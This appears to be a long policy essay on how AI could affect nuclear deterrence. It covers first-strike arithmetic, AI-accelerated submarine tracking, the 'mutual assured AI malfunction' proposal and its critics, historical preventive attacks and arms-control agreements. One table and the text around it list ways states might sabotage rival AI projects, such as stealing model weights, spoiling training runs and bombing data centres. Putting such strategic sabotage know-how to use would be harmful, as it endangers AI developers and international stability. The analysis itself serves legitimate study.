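If A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. On average, two survive.

Missile defence would make up for some of these failures. Suppose B has 600 warheads, slightly fewer than China. A's first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 30, and its defences stop 90 per cent of those, so on average three get through. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', there is a 5 per cent chance that none gets through and an 18 per cent chance that five or more do.

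In practice, the failures would probably be correlated. A single flaw in A's software might affect every truck, and a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A's method works as planned and destroys each of the 200 launchers with 99.9 per cent probability, and a 10 per cent chance that B has found a partial countermeasure, which lowers that probability to 91 per cent. The average is still 99 per cent, but A's chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13 to 74 per cent. If B has the countermeasure, about 18 launchers survive.

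Correlation can therefore make a perfect first strike more likely while making failure much worse. A might find odds of 74 per cent tempting in a desperate crisis, but it could not safely check beforehand whether B had the countermeasure.

A gets no such benefit if its strike and its defence fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B disables the satellites on which both depend, so that the strike destroys only half of the 600 warheads and the defence stops none. The average number of warheads that get through then rises from 3 to 33. Multiplying the failure rates of the two layers is therefore misleading if they share a weakness.

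Nobody has established how many warheads are enough to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a political leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under the same presidents, planned for American forces that could destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which would take hundreds of warheads. Supporters of "minimum deterrence" think a small but assured second strike will deter any adversary, according to *Minimum Deterrence* (2014). Britain seems to accept something similar, since it relies on one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads.

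The three warheads in the example would be enough to deter A by Bundy's standard, but far too few by McNamara's. Bundy's standard is probably the better guide to how a leader would behave in peacetime. It is less reliable in a crisis, when a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might accept being hit by three warheads to avoid being hit by 600.

### How fast each side could move

Defence planners have long assumed that science will advance at a fairly predictable pace during the life of a weapon. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that AI will break this assumption. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years.

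In a paper for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous and colleagues give protein research as one example of how quickly a field can change. Researchers slowly got better at predicting the structures of complex proteins between 1994 and 2016. At that pace, they would not have matched what the AI system AlphaFold then achieved until the 2070s. The paper also lists finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles among the problems for which AI agents could try thousands of ideas and check the results with little effort.

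Submarine detection may be a poor fit for that list. Testing an idea easily requires recordings of submarines whose positions are known. A navy can make these with its own submarines, but software that finds American submarines in American recordings might fail against a Russian one that uses decoys or jamming. Collecting better data would require ships, sensors and time at sea, and AI would speed up that work much less than the analysis.

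AI might shorten construction for both sides. If design and planning take up half of the 11 years needed for a Columbia-class submarine, and AI cuts that half by nine-tenths, the submarine would take about six years. The same proportional cut would reduce the promised three years for the Golden Dome missile shield to about 20 months. Without AI, the shield would be ready eight years before a submarine begun on the same day. That gap would shrink to a little over four years if both sides had AI, but grow to more than nine if only the country building the shield had it.

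Three years may be far too optimistic. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump wants Golden Dome operational by 2028. According to *CBO Tells Merkley*, from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, Congress had set aside $25 billion for missile defence, about 2 per cent of the CBO's estimate for the whole system. A defender also doesn't have to wait for new submarines, because it can build decoys, jam sensors or keep its existing submarines closer to home, probably within months or a few years.

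The most dangerous case would be a software improvement that let A find submarines with sensors it already had. A could introduce it quickly, but B might need years to build quieter submarines, and cheaper countermeasures might not work. Winter-Levy cites Austin Long and Brendan Green's finding that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt to American tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s. The United States was never able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the example shows that a well-funded navy can stay vulnerable for years.

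By speeding up science, AI could also make drones cheaper and give them longer ranges, so Stefanick's arguments about cost and endurance might not hold for the full 20 years of his forecast. AI couldn't stop clouds from blocking lasers or quiet the background noise of the sea. But if it brought the science of the 2050s forward to the 2030s, the warning in *Transparent Oceans?* would apply to submarines under construction now.

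Generous and colleagues think the safest response is to keep many different ways of retaliating ready, because a single discovery would be unlikely to defeat them all. They note that the United States has developed several options that it chose not to deploy. If A had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of three unrelated forces, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of defeating all three. But they acknowledge that keeping so many options ready could start an arms race.

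### What evidence would settle it

The strongest evidence that submarines had become vulnerable would be tracking one continuously for weeks, through bad weather and despite decoys, while it tried to hide. A navy could test this against its own submarines. To be useful in a first strike, the method would also have to track every enemy submarine at once, including those in protected waters. For missile trucks, the equivalent would be an exercise in which software found every launcher in a large area, with a known error rate, while the crews tried to deceive it. A convincing test of missile defence would involve many missiles launched together with realistic decoys.

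The public might learn of a large missile defence test, because rockets and satellites are hard to hide. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would probably stay secret, since a rival that heard of it would change its patrols and look for a countermeasure. Generous and colleagues warn that the lack of public reports should not reassure anyone. Jeremiah's account of following Soviet submarines appeared in an academic journal in 2005, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

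Outsiders can look at government spending for indirect signs of how confident a country is in its missile submarines. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and its navy puts the Columbia class of missile submarines ahead of every other shipbuilding programme. If the United States began to escort its missile submarines or moved warheads back to land, that would suggest it had become less confident in them. But a government can react only to a threat it knows about, so its spending would give no sign of a tracking method that a rival had kept secret.

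## Would a state attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI programme?

A state that bombs a nuclear-armed rival's data centres risks nuclear retaliation, as long as some of the rival's submarines and mobile missiles would survive a first strike. The attacker might take that risk if it thought the rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless. Some writers think the threat of such an attack could prevent a race towards superintelligence, while others think it would make war more likely. The closest precedents are cases in which governments considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme.

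### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival, because the rival may use the AI to dominate everyone else or may lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect the state to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this has little reason to start one. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

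The sabotage could escalate in steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI company's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
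| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would probably make physical attacks unnecessary. A single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would let a spy into most AI companies. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so engineers might blame bad luck for a failure that a foreign agency had caused. Such sabotage would follow the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

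Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would be stable because nobody can protect a large AI project well. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make it take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They also want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm which ones serve only ordinary customers. They see the standoff as temporary, because both sides could escape the threat of sabotage by accepting inspections.

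Sabotage is safest for the attacker when the victim thinks it was an accident, but a threat deters only if the victim knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which is possible without admitting to any particular attack. Even so, a government whose training runs kept failing might buy better chips without considering whether to stop. The proposal also depends on AI companies remaining vulnerable to Chinese spies, while calling for model weights to be kept away from terrorists. If one intelligence agency can get into a company through a flaw in Slack, other intruders probably can too.

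### The reply from RAND

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, answered the proposal within days. Mazarr has since restated its case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so neither can credibly threaten to.

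This objection is strongest if there really are hundreds of targets. If a country trained its best models at five sites, an attacker would need to reach only those five. China would find even that difficult, because its missiles with the range to reach the continental United States carry nuclear warheads. If it put conventional warheads on a few of them, the United States couldn't distinguish them from nuclear missiles by satellite, and the president would have less than half an hour to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. The United States could reach Chinese data centres with bombers and cruise missiles, but these would have to cross air defences that also protect China's nuclear forces.

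Mazarr and his co-authors also doubt that either side would know when to attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI project from an intolerable one. If one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to block the attack, so each would be tempted to attack early. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoia.

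Their most basic objection is that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the deterrence it imitates. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side would have to be ready to strike first at all times, and its threat would work only while the other side's data centres remained vulnerable. A state with nuclear-armed submarines can wait to retaliate, but a state that relied on bombing data centres would have to attack before its rival dispersed them, so an effort to protect them could trigger the attack.

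Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published an answer to their critics. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on that answer among other sources and gives two replies to the complaint that there is no clear line. The first is that vague threats can deter too. Nobody has told Russia exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but Russia would probably send more aircraft if it were sure that none would be shot down. The second is that escalation can show where the line is. China would start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

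The second reply depends on the United States working out who was responsible and why. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government may be unable to identify who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. If it can't, it won't know whose demands to meet, and it might blame the wrong country.

### What would make a government attack

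Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also writing for RAND, ask what would make a government attack, rather than what it should threaten. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from their report: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

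AGI could strengthen or weaken the case for an attack. The shift in power would be large if AGI brought explosive growth and new weapons, but a rival would have time to catch up if armies and companies were slow to adopt it. An attack would work well against a project that depended on a few huge data centres, but badly against one that used many. The harm to the attacker would depend mostly on the response, which could be catastrophic if the target were a nuclear power. Whether conflict seems inevitable depends more on politics than on technology. Chinese leaders could tolerate being second if they thought the United States would use AGI only to grow richer, but not if they expected the country to overthrow them.

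Burdette and Demelash find that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and the first state to keep its lead. These beliefs would raise the danger even if they were wrong. A RAND exercise gives the finding some support. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. However, the participants weren't deciding whether to start a war, and they didn't have to face the consequences of their decisions.

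RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure on leaders to act early especially strong, but might also discourage them from taking a great risk to avoid a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. The leading state would then be the likelier attacker, whereas in most discussions of MAIM a worried China attacks the United States, which is ahead. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI has better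 means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, while a state that is behind has to attack a stronger enemy.

Another RAND researcher, Root (2026), models the same race with game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the United States and China each get 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country gains 1 point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 point instead of 3.

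Root finds that mutual sabotage remains the likely result, and that the rivalry becomes less stable, when the model includes "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The reason may be that a breakthrough could end the game, so a state that expects to win outright doesn't fear punishment. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the accumulating dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other groups.

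This is poor support for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will stop the race, so that little sabotage happens. But in Root's basic game, both sides sabotage each other and neither gives up.

The invented numbers also show why sabotage might stay limited. If each side would lose 200 in a nuclear war, an act of sabotage that gained 1 would be worthwhile only if the chance of it causing a war was below 0.5 per cent. A government might believe the risk was that low for corrupting a training run, but it could hardly believe so for a missile attack on Virginia.

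### Would China notice in time, and could it act?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States is in the lead and China is trying to stop it. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect that, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 25 per cent that all three claims hold.

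Delaney thinks the speed of the takeoff affects whether China would notice in time and have a reason to act. If it took a few weeks, China might find out too late, and if it took many years, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be a threat. A takeoff lasting between several months and a few years would give China a reason to act and time to do it. Chinese intelligence is capable, and American AI companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from it. Some of the evidence is already public, such as METR's findings on Anthropic.

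The evidence is harder to interpret than to get. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might have accurate reports on American data centres and still not see why the data centres mattered. Mazarr similarly describes a Chinese view that the competition is gradual and that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, this scepticism currently makes an attack less likely.

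Delaney lists China's options in order of severity. It could launch cyberattacks, pay American criminals to cut cables or blow up equipment, assassinate leading researchers, fire conventional missiles, use small nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before. The high-altitude explosions might set American AI back by years, but they would start the nuclear war China had hoped to deter.

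China also has alternatives to attacking. If it can steal American models even late in a takeoff, it may never fall far behind, although it has fewer chips to run them on. Russia can't compete in AI at all, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack. Russia also has seven times as many warheads in its stockpile as China, which would make the United States more cautious about retaliating.

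Whether the United States would back down is also uncertain because private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI. China would therefore be threatening a government that might not fully control the project. Delaney expects that the government would take charge if attacks began. But a president who told companies to stop after a Chinese attack would look weak, and officials who favoured confrontation might prevail. A joint slowdown would be easier to accept, because the president could present it as a safety measure.

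Delaney's figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance of a serious attack followed by American defiance, though he doesn't calculate this. His first two claims together give a 42 per cent chance that China disrupts American AI for six months or more, and in four out of ten of those cases the United States refuses to back down. Such cases need not lead to war, since the attack might be a cyberattack and the response might be better security. Even so, the figure seems much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely. The two are compatible if nearly all the attacks Delaney expects are covert. His estimates are one analyst's judgement, and changing each by ten percentage points could move the 25 per cent as low as 15 or as high as 39.

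### How states have treated rivals' nuclear programmes

The United States had the best opportunity in history for a preventive attack between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some prominent people wanted to act before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, though historians disagree about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one.

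The United States never launched a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It had fewer than a dozen bombs in 1946, and a military review in 1949 concluded that even a full atomic offensive wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have taken much of Western Europe. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong, and a democracy at peace would have struggled to justify one.

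The debate intensified after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and President Truman's administration disowned the speech. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. His government formally rejected preventive war the following year. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons against Europe and perhaps American cities.

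This history counts somewhat against Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack when doing so would preserve a monopoly. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon of its time and did not go to war to keep it. But it had few bombs and a tired army, and an AI leader might have much better means of stopping a rival.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy greatly feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would take part in action against the programme or tolerate American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. Military planners studied air strikes, a blockade and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study then argued that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify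 the risks of attacking, that the United States might not know about every site, and that China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so nuclear deterrence can't fully explain the decision, but it had a huge army and a treaty with the Soviet Union. The advisers' main reasons were that the shift in power would be small and the effect of an attack temporary. These closely match two of Burdette and Demelash's variables.

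The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, after China had tested a hydrogen bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. American officials signalled that they would oppose a war. China dispersed its leaders and put its forces on alert, but it also agreed to talks, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Historians still dispute whether Moscow was seriously considering a strike or was trying to frighten China into negotiating.

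China's missiles couldn't reach Moscow, and the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed most of China's small arsenal. But a single surviving missile might have hit a city in the Soviet Far East, and a war with a country of 800 million people could have lasted for years. The case is encouraging evidence for nuclear deterrence, though other fears, such as that of a long war, also discouraged an attack.

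On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and wanted to strike before it was running because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, was at war with Iran and did little in response. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in a similar raid in 2007, and Syria didn't rebuild it.

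In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior scientists, arguing that Iran was getting dangerously close to a bomb. Iran had enriched about 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that it wasn't building a weapon. On 22 June the United States joined in, using bombs designed to reach the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days. Officials disagreed about whether the strikes had delayed the programme by months or years, and international inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was.

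The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again by 28 February 2026. The American government again gave the nuclear programme as one of its reasons, but the war had wider aims, so it is a less clear example of preventive attack. It does show that the 2025 strikes hadn't settled the dispute over the programme, which supports the earlier doubt that a single raid on a rival's data centres would end the race.

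### Whether nuclear weapons protected the targets

In all of these cases, the countries that suffered an open attack on their nuclear programmes had no nuclear weapons. That pattern is reassuring, but states also held back from attacking rivals without nuclear weapons, including the Soviet Union before 1949 and China in 1964, which weakens the evidence that the weapons themselves prevent attack. The United States prepared plans to bomb a North Korean reactor in 1994 but chose to negotiate. North Korea then had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most, but it could shell Seoul.

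There have also been very few cases in which a government seriously considered attacking the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. Even if there had been five and none had led to an attack, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The larger difficulty is that a country's first bomb makes an attack on that country more dangerous and also removes most of the reason for one, which was to prevent the bomb. The historical record can't show which of these effects explains the restraint. An AI race would separate them, because China and the United States already have nuclear weapons but neither has superintelligence. Either state could still prevent what it fears, but it would face nuclear retaliation for trying.

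The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 comes closer to this situation. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. Most of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. His aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even.

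In the earlier model of preventive attack, a state facing a very rapid loss of power would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 8 per cent. If Kennedy's estimate was sincere, he accepted a risk at least four times as high to prevent a smaller shift. The Soviet Union would have gained more missiles within range of the United States, but the United States could still have retaliated. Kennedy may have exaggerated afterwards, and he had other reasons to act, such as having publicly warned the Soviets not to put such missiles in Cuba. Even so, the crisis is good evidence that a nuclear arsenal doesn't always stop a rival from using force to prevent a shift in power.

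The end of the Cuban missile crisis is more comforting. The blockade gave both leaders time to make a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. But Kennedy didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. A government planning a raid on a data centre could know just as little about how its rival would respond.

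Nuclear weapons seem to protect a country much less against covert cyberattacks than against bombing. According to American press reports in 2017, President Obama ordered more cyberattacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, when North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons three times. Outsiders can't tell how many launches failed because of the attacks, but North Korea didn't start a war over them.

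### How an AI programme differs from a nuclear one

A plant that makes highly enriched uranium has few uses besides weapons, and inspectors can measure what it produces. AI progress is much harder to observe, because satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that anyone checking a country's AI work would have to examine its military and commercial secrets.

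A government that attacked whenever its analysts raised the alarm would hit some harmless programmes. Suppose that one in ten suspicious programmes is about to give its owner a decisive lead, and that analysts judge 80 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly. Only 31 per cent of their alarms would be correct, so the government would hit more than twice as many harmless programmes as dangerous ones. American estimates of Iran's intentions were disputed even though inspectors had been measuring its uranium for years.

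Israel could destroy the Osirak reactor because it was a single target. An AI model's weights fit on a few disks, and their owner can keep copies in many places. If any of 20 data centres could run the model and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. A state trying to find every missile truck has the same problem. An attack that missed some data centres might still slow the rival's research by leaving it with far fewer chips, and so fewer running copies of the model, but it wouldn't take away what the model could already do.

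The concentration of computing power therefore matters a great deal, and the two camps disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable so that threats against them remain credible. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening them so that an attack isn't worth attempting, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Delaney thinks computing power is still centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. If a country starts dispersing its computing power, a rival has a stronger reason to attack before the work is finished, although the danger should fall afterwards.

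There is also no defined line that a rival's AI programme would have to cross to provoke an attack. A nuclear test is a single event that seismometers can detect on the other side of the world. Delaney considers whether AI that improves itself could serve as a similar line, and finds it too gradual. A country could add computers and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step seemed worth a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and thinks this will calm leaders who are tempted to attack. But a government that had tolerated every small step could suddenly realise that it had only months left to act, with most of the non-violent options already gone.

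The decision to attack would be easier if the two states were already at war over something else. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Each would then be looking for military targets in the other's territory, and a data centre that helped to plan air strikes would be a military target even if nobody was thinking about superintelligence.

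## Can agreements, restraint and AI tools lower the risk in time?

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to negotiate before considering an attack, and the rival could try to reassure it. The great powers have already made several promises about nuclear weapons and AI, though few are binding. New measures against false alarms look achievable because every side would benefit from following them. A state would find it much harder to make a believable promise about how it would use a decisive lead in AI.

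### What the existing agreements require

New START limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Before it expired in February 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the offer, that his administration wants a new agreement that includes China, and that no negotiations have begun.

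| Agreement or statement | States | What it requires now |
|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | US, Russia | Nothing |
| Launch notifications and risk reduction centres | US, Russia | Warning the other side before certain missile launches |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Most states, including the US, Russia, China, France and the UK | Pursuing negotiations to end the nuclear arms race, with no deadline |
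| Statement on human control (2024) | US, China | Nothing enforceable |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 (2025) | All UN members | Nothing, because it is a recommendation |
| Shenzhen declaration (2026) | US, Russia, China | Holding a dialogue, with no date |
| Understanding on military AI (2026) | US, China | Unclear |

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met to review it in spring 2026, but a review conference makes decisions by consensus and can't order any country to give up warheads.

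Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed that statement in 1985. Five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The same five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says these talks have produced no tangible results on arms control.

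A more hopeful reading is that the three powers had no joint channel in February and China is now part of one, as Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026) points out. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. That might signal a change of policy or only a host's politeness. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and naming negotiators there would be better evidence that the dialogue is real.

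The promises about AI are even vaguer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states, in Resolution 80/23, to keep human control over command systems that use AI. More than 100 states voted for the resolution. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both have said that humans will make any decision to launch. They apparently accept the principle but don't want other countries to write rules for their command systems.

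The day after the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version would allow an AI to take smaller actions on its own, such as jamming a radar. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

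Even a clear requirement for human involvement might do little about the dangers in warning and command. It would still be met if an officer ordered a strike because an AI had wrongly reported an attack. The Arms Control Association calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, since there is no agreement on what it means or how to enforce it. The association proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear states, followed by technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

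The United States and China could discuss this in their "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They agreed to it in September, and it was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### What the three powers could agree next

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) recommends starting with an agreement between China, Russia and the United States to give notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, so only one between China and the United States is missing. China voluntarily warned the United States before two missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a risk reduction centre like those that American and Russian officials staff around the clock. On 11 September 2001 these centres helped reassure the Kremlin that America's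 raised defences were not aimed at Russia.

These measures would make a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack, and they don't need inspectors. A state could disguise an attack as a test, but announcing one missile would do little to hide a strike on hundreds of targets.

Limits on weapons are harder to agree on. The same article suggests that all three might voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China probably wouldn't reach even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the limit without giving anything up, but the article warns that it might be unstable without verification. The Arms Control Association wants the five oldest nuclear powers to freeze their forces at their present size, which would leave China with about a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

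China has a deeper objection to openness. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* explains that because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, its fairly small force has to survive an attack, and it relies on secrecy for this. Data that would let others verify a limit would also help them find targets. Better AI worsens this problem because an attacker could use it to learn more from a list of bases and launchers. A treaty that required China to tell the United States only how many launchers it had, and not where they were, would be safer for China but much harder to verify.

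### Fail-safe reviews

A government can reduce some risks without anyone else's agreement. One way is a fail-safe review, an independent, periodic check that nuclear forces are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology properly before using it. A new review would therefore have to cover more than the launch system, for instance an intelligence tool whose summaries reach the president.

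In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought such reviews would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 10 per cent. That would lower the experts' estimate for 2045 from 5 to 4 per cent and the superforecasters' from 1 to 0.9 per cent.

This would be a large benefit from a cheap measure, but AI could easily cancel it. If an AI takeoff were equally likely to double or halve the yearly risk, the average risk would rise by a quarter, exactly offsetting a 20 per cent cut.

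The experts' figure may also be too high. Their answers elsewhere in the survey imply that a mistaken or accidental detonation before 2030 would precede only about 5 per cent of catastrophes. Even if such detonations continued at the same rate until 2045, they would precede fewer than a fifth, so preventing all of them would reduce the total risk by less than 20 per cent. To reach the experts' figure, the reviews would also have to make leaders less likely to start a nuclear war deliberately, perhaps by giving them more time to think in a crisis.

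### How an AI leader could show restraint

Fail-safe reviews don't address the fears of a state that expects a rival to become unbeatable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince such a state that it wouldn't engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. They consider several kinds of costly signal, because a promise alone is easy to fake.

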